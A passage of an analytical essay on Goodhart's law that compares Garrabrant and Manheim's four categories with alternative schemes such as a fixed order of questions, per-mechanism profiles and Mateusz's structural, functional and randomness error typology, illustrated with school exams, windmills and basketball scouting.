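The rule works less well when writers divide up the proxy differently. Mateusz replaces the proxy with two variables, one that a person sets and one that they read the result from. This changes the meaning of "regressional" to describe an effect where an action raises the measure directly as well as through the goal. Suppose coaching raises a pupil's mark by 2 points, 1 from added knowledge and 1 from exam tricks. Mateusz would call the point from exam tricks regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it causal if the school is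 the regulator, because the school's own action changed what a mark indicates.

He also rules out treating regressional noise as a purely random component of the diagram, on the grounds that nothing else in the diagram affects such components. In the joint paper's simple model, the regressional effect consists entirely of random noise. Nobody disputes the facts about the coaching. The two classifications differ here because they define "regressional" differently.

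Even a change of units can make part of a regressional effect disappear. In the mock exam example, pupils who got 4 in the mock averaged 2 in the real exam. Suppose the school instead ranks pupils by their predicted mark, which is half the mock mark. It selects the same pupils and they do just as well, but now it expects 2 and gets 2. The formula for correlated normal variables in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* allows for this, because a sufficiently negative covariance between goal and error can make the goal equal to the proxy or even higher. The school will still usually miss its best pupil, which is the other part of what people mean by a regressional effect. Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest proxy value selects the same pupils in either unit, so the change makes no practical difference.

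The analyst also has to identify the goal. The reader who objected to Garrabrant's sugar example and the person who replied were both right about sugar, but they described different failures because they had different goals in mind. The reader thought of sweetness as a proxy for calories. More sugar always means more calories, so that relation breaks only when somebody invents artificial sweeteners. The person who replied treated sugar as a proxy for what is good for the person eating it, and that relation breaks when people eat a lot of sugar.

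The year in which health is measured can matter too. Good health may allow a person to walk more this year, and the walking may improve their health next year. A diagram can represent both effects by giving health a separate variable for each year. The steps the employer counts are then an effect of this year's health and a cause of next year's. Only next year's health can be a goal, because the earlier health can no longer be changed.

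### Which cases count as ordinary

Extremal effects require a reference distribution, and a small model from Neth shows how much can depend on it. The world contains two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and its total value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The regulator can't easily measure beauty, so the proxy is happiness alone. Suppose both start at 2. Happiness can rise to 4 without any loss of beauty, which raises their total from 4 to 6. The regulator can then raise happiness only slightly more, to about 4.25, and this uses up all the resources that beauty needs, so the total falls to about 4.25.

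The same formula describes two regulators with different histories. If there have ordinarily been resources to spare, more happiness has always meant a better world. The world then gets worse in a region where this is no longer true, which fits the extremal definition. If resources have always been fully used, more happiness has always come at the expense of beauty, and a regulator with good records would already have seen the trade-off that makes the world worse.

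Manheim and Garrabrant limit this choice by referring to the worlds in which somebody observed the relation between proxy and goal. The worlds a given regulator observed are a matter of record. There is still some room for judgement, because a regulator could compare a city with its own past or with every other city, but an analyst can say which comparison the regulator made before acting.

Neth also uses this example to show that whether maximizing the proxy did harm depends on the starting point. A regulator who begins with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, with 4.25 instead of 4. One who begins with 3 of each ends up in the same world but is worse off, with 4.25 instead of 6. The starting point is a fact, so two analysts who disagree about the harm can check it.

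The category depends partly on whether the regulator changes the world or chooses among possible worlds. In Neth's model, optimization changes the state of the world, so the regulator's failure would be causal if the change itself broke the relation between proxy and goal. If the regulator were instead choosing among possible worlds, the numbers would be the same, but the failure could only be regressional or extremal. An analyst could tell the two cases apart by watching the regulator, but not from the formula alone.

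### Regulator, agent or surroundings

Suppose a teacher changes a pupil's mark from 58 to 60, the pass mark. According to Manheim and Garrabrant's footnote on the teacher who alters grades, the category depends on whether the teacher is the regulator or an agent.

If the teacher was using marks to find out what the class had learned, the teacher is the regulator and has spoiled their own measure, so the effect is causal. If the education ministry was using marks to judge schools while the teacher wanted a bonus, the ministry is the regulator and the effect is adversarial, although the teacher, as the agent, produced it by manipulating the metric. If the analyst treats the teacher as a regulator whose goal is the bonus, nothing has gone wrong.

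The category depends partly on what the teacher wanted, which is a fact that a colleague may know. But even when the facts are clear, the analyst can still have to choose whose goal to use. A teacher might want to know what the class has learned and also want this pupil to graduate, in a school that the ministry judges by its marks. The changed mark misleads both the teacher and the ministry. The effect is causal for the teacher and adversarial for the ministry, and both classifications can be true, just as a sale is income for the shop and an expense for the customer.

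Neth's example of a university department that counts publications is ambiguous in the same way. Its members start to flood journals with variations of one paper, so the count rises while the research gets worse. They have misled themselves if they chose the target, but if a dean imposed it, they are agents with goals of their own.

Deciding whether to treat something as an agent or as part of the environment is harder. Mateusz describes the adversarial category as a special case of the environment changing between when somebody learns the relation between proxy and goal and when they use it, so he doesn't need agents to define it. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* mentions organisms in an evolution experiment that learned to play dead under observation so that the experimenters wouldn't remove them. The post lists this under "generalization", its name for changes in the relation that come from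 outside the system being optimized. Yet it introduces the organisms as an example of deceptive behaviour, and it defines adversarial effects by a deceptive agent with its own goal. It leaves open whether anybody can clearly distinguish such an agent from an honest one.

The organisms behave differently when observed than when unobserved, whether or not survival counts as their goal. This matters to the experimenters because the behaviour responds to the test. If they design a new test and keep selecting, the organisms may adapt to that one too, whereas the weather would not adapt to a new thermometer. Keeping a test secret can reveal this kind of response without the experimenters having to decide what an agent is. They would need to decide that only if the adversarial definition also requires intentions.

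### The case of power

The writer who couldn't classify the effect of power on agreement first called it adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again.

Let M be how much agreement an idea receives, S how sound it is and D how much people defer to the person who proposed it, so that M = S + D. A manager who picks the proposals that won the most agreement last year will tend to pick those presented in person, when deference was highest, which is a regressional effect. A manager who seeks a promotion in order to win more arguments is raising D, which is a causal effect. If people who want a pay rise pretend to agree, the effect is adversarial.

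"Power" therefore covers at least three kinds of episode, and the writer's changes of mind make sense if they were thinking of a different one each time. In the post, the writer called power regressional on the grounds that a person might grab it without meaning any harm, simply because they had found a noise variable. But grabbing power raises the variable, so it is causal under the joint paper's definitions, whatever the motive. The writer also remarks that many of the post's causal examples could move to the regressional category, because they too feel like optimizing noise. The two categories differ in whether the person raises the noise variable or picks cases where it is already high.

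The manager could resolve most of the uncertainty about power with two tests. If proposals circulate without names, staff can't defer to whoever made them, so the remaining agreement reflects the ideas. If the names are known but votes are anonymous, people who were only pretending to agree can vote against a proposal, while those persuaded by the manager's status will still vote for it. No test of the staff could settle whether Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes people who defer without any plan, because the category's definition is unclear on that point.

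### What a stated model settles

Once an analyst names the regulator, three of the four choices are settled. The goal is what the regulator wants, the proxy is what the regulator acts on, and the reference distribution is what the regulator has observed. The fourth choice is which other variables to include, and evidence favours the diagram that predicts more.

The categories are therefore relative to a regulator, but they aren't arbitrary. Whether a road goes uphill or downhill depends on a driver's direction, but the driver can't choose the gradient. Similarly, the category for the two farmers with identical scales depended on what each expected of his scales. An outside analyst may find that a strange basis for a classification, but can still find out what the farmers expected by asking them.

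Stating the model also separates the causal category from the regressional and extremal ones, provided the model specifies who acted and whether they selected or intervened. Stating the model can't separate categories whose definitions overlap within it. The definitions in *A Model of Goodhart's Law* are unusually precise, but two of them still overlap. The post measures efficiency by the cosine of the angle between the direction of change that raises the proxy fastest and the direction that raises the goal fastest. An efficiency of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative number means that improving the proxy makes the goal worse. The regressional mechanism has an efficiency below 1, and the extremal mechanism has an efficiency below 0 over some stretch of the optimization. Every number below 0 is also below 1, so under these definitions the regressional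 category includes the extremal one.

The post's experiment fits both the extremal and regressional categories. It trained a small neural network on 10 data points from a noisy straight-line relation, with the error on those points as the proxy and the error on separate test data as the goal. The training error kept falling, but the test error fell only for the first 10 passes through the data, then began to rise as the angle between the two directions went past 90 degrees. The post calls this extremal. Elsewhere it describes the gap between training and test results as regressional, and a network that fits 10 noisy points ever more closely is partly fitting their noise. The failure belongs to both categories even though the regulator, the proxy, the goal and the data are all known.

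## Redefinitions that would make the categories exclusive

The small neural network belongs to two categories even though everything about it is known, so only a change to the definitions can put a case like that in a single category. There are at least four ways to change the definitions: delete a category, rank the categories, let a case belong to several at once, or sort failures by something else.

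### Dropping the regressional category

The regressional category is the hardest to make exclusive, because practically every real measure contains some noise, so practically every failure is partly regressional. The LessWrong user grue_slinky proposes removing it. Suppose that height is an imperfect proxy for basketball ability, that taller men are always better on average, and that none of the other three categories applies. Seven-footers are then better on average than men of 6 feet 3 inches, even if the best player in the world is 6 feet 3. Height was an imperfect measure before any team recruited by it, and it is no worse among very tall men. It therefore hasn't ceased to be a good measure, as Strathern's version of the law requires, and no regularity has collapsed, as Goodhart's version requires. grue_slinky knows that the correlation coefficient usually falls when a regulator keeps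 only the top scorers, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind.

Keeping the regressional category requires a broader law, and grue_slinky suggests two. The narrower one counts only losses beyond those that the imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. It is grue_slinky's favourite because "Goodhart" suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong, but it still excludes purely regressional losses. The other is that attempts to optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy will often fail. This includes regressional losses, but it also applies to almost anyone who has made a choice with incomplete information.

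The unavoidable loss can still be surprisingly large. Suppose that exam marks and real ability are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9. Only about 54 per cent of the pupils in the top 1 per cent by marks are also in the top 1 per cent by ability. A school that gives prizes to the ten highest scorers in a year of 1,000 will typically give four or five of them to pupils who are not among the ten most able. grue_slinky accepts that this effect, known as "the tails come apart", is unintuitive, and suggests that "regressional" could sensibly mean that closely correlated variables diverge more than people naively expect. Whether a case was regressional would then depend on what somebody expected. The same ten prizes would be a Goodhart effect for a head teacher who expected ten correct choices, but not for a statistician who expected five or six.

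Deleting the regressional category would also remove something close to the usual explanation of the law. LessWrong's reference page, *Goodhart's Law*, defines the law as a proxy ceasing to be a good proxy, and grue_slinky uses that wording against the category. But the page explains the law by saying that an optimizer pursues the entire proxy and not just the part that somebody wanted, which is very close to Garrabrant's description of a regressional effect.

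grue_slinky's argument applies only to steady proxies, and some kinds of noise make a proxy unsteady. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* warns that tests of an algorithm before its release can miss this. These cases still need a category. If regressional effects no longer exist, the scholarship fund's damaged scanner is simply extremal, which removes one overlap. But the fund then has to know whether its proxy is steady before it can say whether it has a Goodhart problem at all, and a thousand past candidates may not reveal that.

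The proposal removes the most common form of co-occurrence, but the remaining three categories can still overlap. Scouts paid by the inch who bring back Robert Wadlow still produce an effect that is both adversarial and extremal. The proposal also has a practical drawback. Garrabrant's regressional category includes the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because a Bayes estimate corrects for it, but bidders have to know about the problem before they will make the correction. A milder change is to keep the category and mark the steady case as harmless, roughly as *Take Goodhart Seriously* does with its benign grade.

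### Asking the questions in a fixed order

An analyst can instead keep all four names and stop at the first one that fits:

1. Did another party with a different goal respond to the measure? If so, the effect is adversarial.
2. If not, did the regulator intervene? If so, the effect is causal.
3. If not, did the case leave the reference distribution? If so, the effect is extremal.
4. If not, the effect is regressional.

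Every failure now gets exactly one label, but the label doesn't change how the failure happened. The insurer from the first section could likewise classify all losses that a fire led to as fire damage, including the hall carpet that the fire brigade soaked, even though water ruined the carpet.

The original definitions partly support this order. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher who alters grades as a different case if the teacher is an agent, which is a reason to ask about agents before interventions. The question about noise has to come last because regressional effects are nearly always present, so asking it first would classify almost every case as regressional.

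The order of the two middle questions is harder to justify. *Embedded Agency* predicts that extremal effects will appear at higher levels of optimization than causal ones, so an analyst who wanted to start with the effects of the hardest optimization would ask about the reference distribution before interventions. Swapping the questions this way would change the label for the planner who built 50 windmills and slowed the wind from causal to extremal. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways. The order of the questions doesn't affect the label for the four combinations with at most one yes, but it determines the label for the other four.

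A school test can show how much one label leaves out. Suppose that a school wants to offer an advanced course to its best mathematicians and admits the pupils with the highest marks. They average 90, but a long oral exam later puts their true level at 70 on the same scale. Four things account for the difference of 20 points:

- Luck with the questions added 4 points.
- The last part of the test, which only pupils with more than 80 points reach, rewards speed instead of understanding. Nobody in the trial of the test got that far. This added 3 points.
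- The school had given every pupil lessons in exam technique, which added 5 points.
- Some parents hired tutors who had obtained questions in advance, which added 8 points.

The figures are averages for the pupils whom the school admitted. (If nobody had leaked the questions, some other pupils would have got in.)

The parents have their own goal and responded to the measure, so the procedure stops at its first question and labels the case adversarial. Suppose the school follows Garrabrant's advice for adversarial effects and keeps the next paper secret. This removes the 8 points from the tutors but none of the other 12. The next year, the case is causal because the school still teaches exam technique. If the school stops those lessons, the case becomes extremal, and if it also removes the speed questions, the case becomes regressional. The school would discover its four problems one year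 at a time, although all of them were present from the start.

The label also doesn't depend on how much each cause contributed. If the tutors had added a tenth of a point and luck had added 12, the case would still be labeled adversarial.

Marks alone may not be enough to answer the questions either. A second sitting with new exam questions would remove both the luck and the benefit of the leak, so the admitted pupils would score on average at least 12 points lower. The school couldn't tell from this drop how much of those 12 points came from cheating. It would have to find out which pupils had used the tutors and compare them with the rest.

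### A profile instead of a label

If the school kept repeating the procedure until it had found every effect, it would end up with a list. A simpler way to get the list is to ask all the questions and keep all the answers:

- Did selection pick up random error?
- Did optimization leave the reference distribution?
- Did somebody intervene and change the relation between proxy and goal?
- Did another party with a different goal respond to the measure?

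The question about intervention now refers to "somebody" instead of "the regulator" so that an analyst can answer it separately from the last question, which covers who acted. The answers for the school are as follows.

| Source of the extra marks | Points | Random error? | Outside the reference distribution? | Intervention? | Another party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck with the questions | 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
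| Speed questions | 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lessons in exam technique | 5 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Leaked questions | 8 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Four questions allow 16 profiles. Garrabrant's names divide these up unevenly.

| Did another party respond? | How many of the other three answers are yes? | Number of profiles | Existing name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1 | None needed |
| No | One | 3 | Regressional, extremal or causal |
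| No | Two or three | 4 | None |
| Yes | None | 1 | None |
| Yes | One or more | 7 | Adversarial |

Seven profiles share the name "adversarial". Manheim and Garrabrant's subtypes separate some of them. For example, their normal cobra effect involves an intervention by the agent, unlike their non-causal cobra effect.

Four of the profiles have no name of their own. In each, more than one thing goes wrong and no other party is involved. Garrabrant's normal distribution inside a circle combines random error with an unfamiliar region. A school that coaches all its pupils in exam technique and then admits the highest scorers combines random error with an intervention. The 50 windmills combine an intervention with an unfamiliar region. If the old wind records were also noisy, the planner who picked the site with the highest reading has all three problems.

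These unnamed profiles are probably much more common among real measures than two of the named ones, purely extremal and purely causal, which are rare if noise is nearly always present. People who call a case "extremal" usually mean that it is both extremal and regressional, and leave out "regressional" because they take it for granted.

In the remaining unnamed profile, another party responds to the measure but no failure occurs. For example, pupils may hear about the advanced course, want a place on it, and study more mathematics. If each extra mark reflects as much extra knowledge as before, the test still works as well as it did.

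Profiles exclude one another, since a case can't have two different answers to the same question. However, "regressional" and "extremal" are no longer alternatives. Like "tall" and "left-handed", they can both apply at once, so there is no need to find a border between them. The damaged scanner gets a yes for random error and a yes for leaving the reference distribution.

But a profile of a whole case can't distinguish co-occurrence from overlap. Suppose one basketball team picks Wadlow itself, while its scouts, whom it pays by the inch, pass over good players for slightly taller ones. At another team, the scouts bring back Wadlow, while the team itself picks the slightly taller players. Both teams get a yes for random error, unfamiliar region and another party, but the scouts produced the extremal effect only at the second team. To separate the two cases, the analyst needs a row for each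 mechanism, as in the school's table, and has to identify the mechanisms before filling it in.

The questions also get no easier to answer, because an analyst still has to decide how far a case must be from the ordinary ones to count as outside them, and whether people who defer to a powerful colleague without any plan are responding to a measure. In a profile, a disagreement about one answer affects only one column, whereas in the fixed order it could change the only label the case has.

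### Sorting by the analyst's mistake

A more radical alternative is to classify what the regulator got wrong instead of what happened to the proxy. Mateusz published a typology of this kind in March 2025, written at the research organization Convergence Analysis, and credits the ideas to a colleague named only as Justin. The typology rests on the premise that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding how three variables are related: the intervention someone controls, the target they care about, and the measure they use to assess the target.

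A causal diagram of these variables has three components, and the typology has a class of error for each:

- A **structural error** is a mistake about which variables matter or which ones affect which. Researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, for instance, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- A **functional error** is a mistake about the formula that connects the variables. Biologists once expected an animal's metabolic rate to grow as the 2/3 power of its mass, until Max Kleiber's observations suggested the 3/4 power.
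- A **randomness error**, which Mateusz also calls a calibration error, is a mistake about the distribution of the random components. People who assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are will prepare too little for them.

Kleiber's example shows why Mateusz treats extremal effects as a special case of functional error. For an animal twice as heavy as another, the two formulas predict a metabolic rate 1.59 or 1.68 times as high, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy data. For one 10,000 times as heavy, they predict a rate 464 or 1,000 times as high.

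The typology also classifies mistakes by when they arose. In a **learning failure**, the diagram was wrong from the start. In a **transfer failure**, it was right at first but out of date by the time somebody acted on it. In a **non-interference failure**, it was right until the person's own action made it wrong. Combining these three causes with the three classes of error gives nine combinations.

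Mateusz's appendix places Garrabrant's four categories within this scheme.

| Garrabrant's category | How the typology describes it |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The intervention affects the measure directly, as well as through the target |
| Causal | A structural error, such as an intervention that has no effect on the target |
| Extremal | A special case of functional error |
| Adversarial | A special case of the environment changing after somebody learned the diagram |

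The four categories don't correspond one-to-one with the three classes of error. Overlooking a direct link from intervention to measure is a structural error, because that link is an arrow in the diagram. This puts the regressional category in the same class as the causal one. The adversarial category describes when the diagram became wrong, and could involve any of the three classes. No category corresponds specifically to randomness errors, although most writers would classify regressional effects there.

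Structural errors and causal effects do not correspond exactly. As *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* points out, a structural error can also lead to a regressional or extremal effect. A causal effect can also occur without any error. For Manheim and Garrabrant, the well-informed planner who stops at 25 windmills still produces a Goodhart effect, but under the typology the planner has made no error.

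Mateusz counts a Goodhart failure only when the result disappoints somebody who then sees that they should have acted differently. This is close to grue_slinky's proposal, because it excludes a steady but noisy proxy. If the school with the advanced course forgot to allow for luck, it would expect too much of the pupils it admitted. But it would have admitted the same pupils if it had allowed for luck, so the 4 points from luck do not count as a failure. The speed questions are a functional error that was there from the start. The lessons in exam technique are a non-interference failure, because marks depended mainly on knowledge until the school itself gave pupils another way to raise them. The leak is a transfer failure, because the parents changed how pupils got their marks after the school had tried out the test.

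This helps the school in a way the original labels don't, because each entry suggests what the school should have investigated and when. But the typology leaves out harm that nobody could have avoided. If the school had known about all four problems and had no better way to choose, it would have admitted the same pupils, with the same true level of 70, and this would not count as a failure under the typology.

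The typology's own classes are mutually exclusive only with an added rule. Mateusz thinks of learning a diagram as a sequence in which a person must get the structure right before the function, and (approximately) the function before the randomness. An analyst can then classify a failure by the earliest step that went wrong. This rule is another version of the fixed order of questions, and it also hides later mistakes.

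Even a single mistake can belong to either of two classes, depending on how the diagram is written. Suppose that luck changes pupils' marks with a standard deviation of 10 points, but a school believes it is 5. If the diagram defines the mark as knowledge plus luck, the school has the wrong distribution for luck, which is a randomness error. If the diagram instead defines the mark as knowledge plus 10 times luck, with luck measured in standard deviations, the school has the right distribution but the wrong multiplier, which is a functional error. Both diagrams make the same predictions about pupils, marks and lessons.

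The three causes of failure have a similar problem. Mateusz concedes that an action appears to change a diagram only because the diagram has left something out. If so, every non-interference failure is, strictly speaking, also a learning failure. For example, a diagram that included the number of windmills would have predicted the slower wind.

One of Mateusz's own examples fits two classes of error. Studies seemed to show that people who drank a little alcohol were healthier than people who drank none. But many of the non-drinkers had a history of alcohol abuse, and once researchers took this into account, the benefit largely disappeared. Mateusz lists the mistake as a functional error because the curve relating alcohol to health had the wrong shape. It had the wrong shape because the studies left out past abuse, which affects both whether people drink now and how healthy they are, and leaving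 out a shared cause is a structural error.
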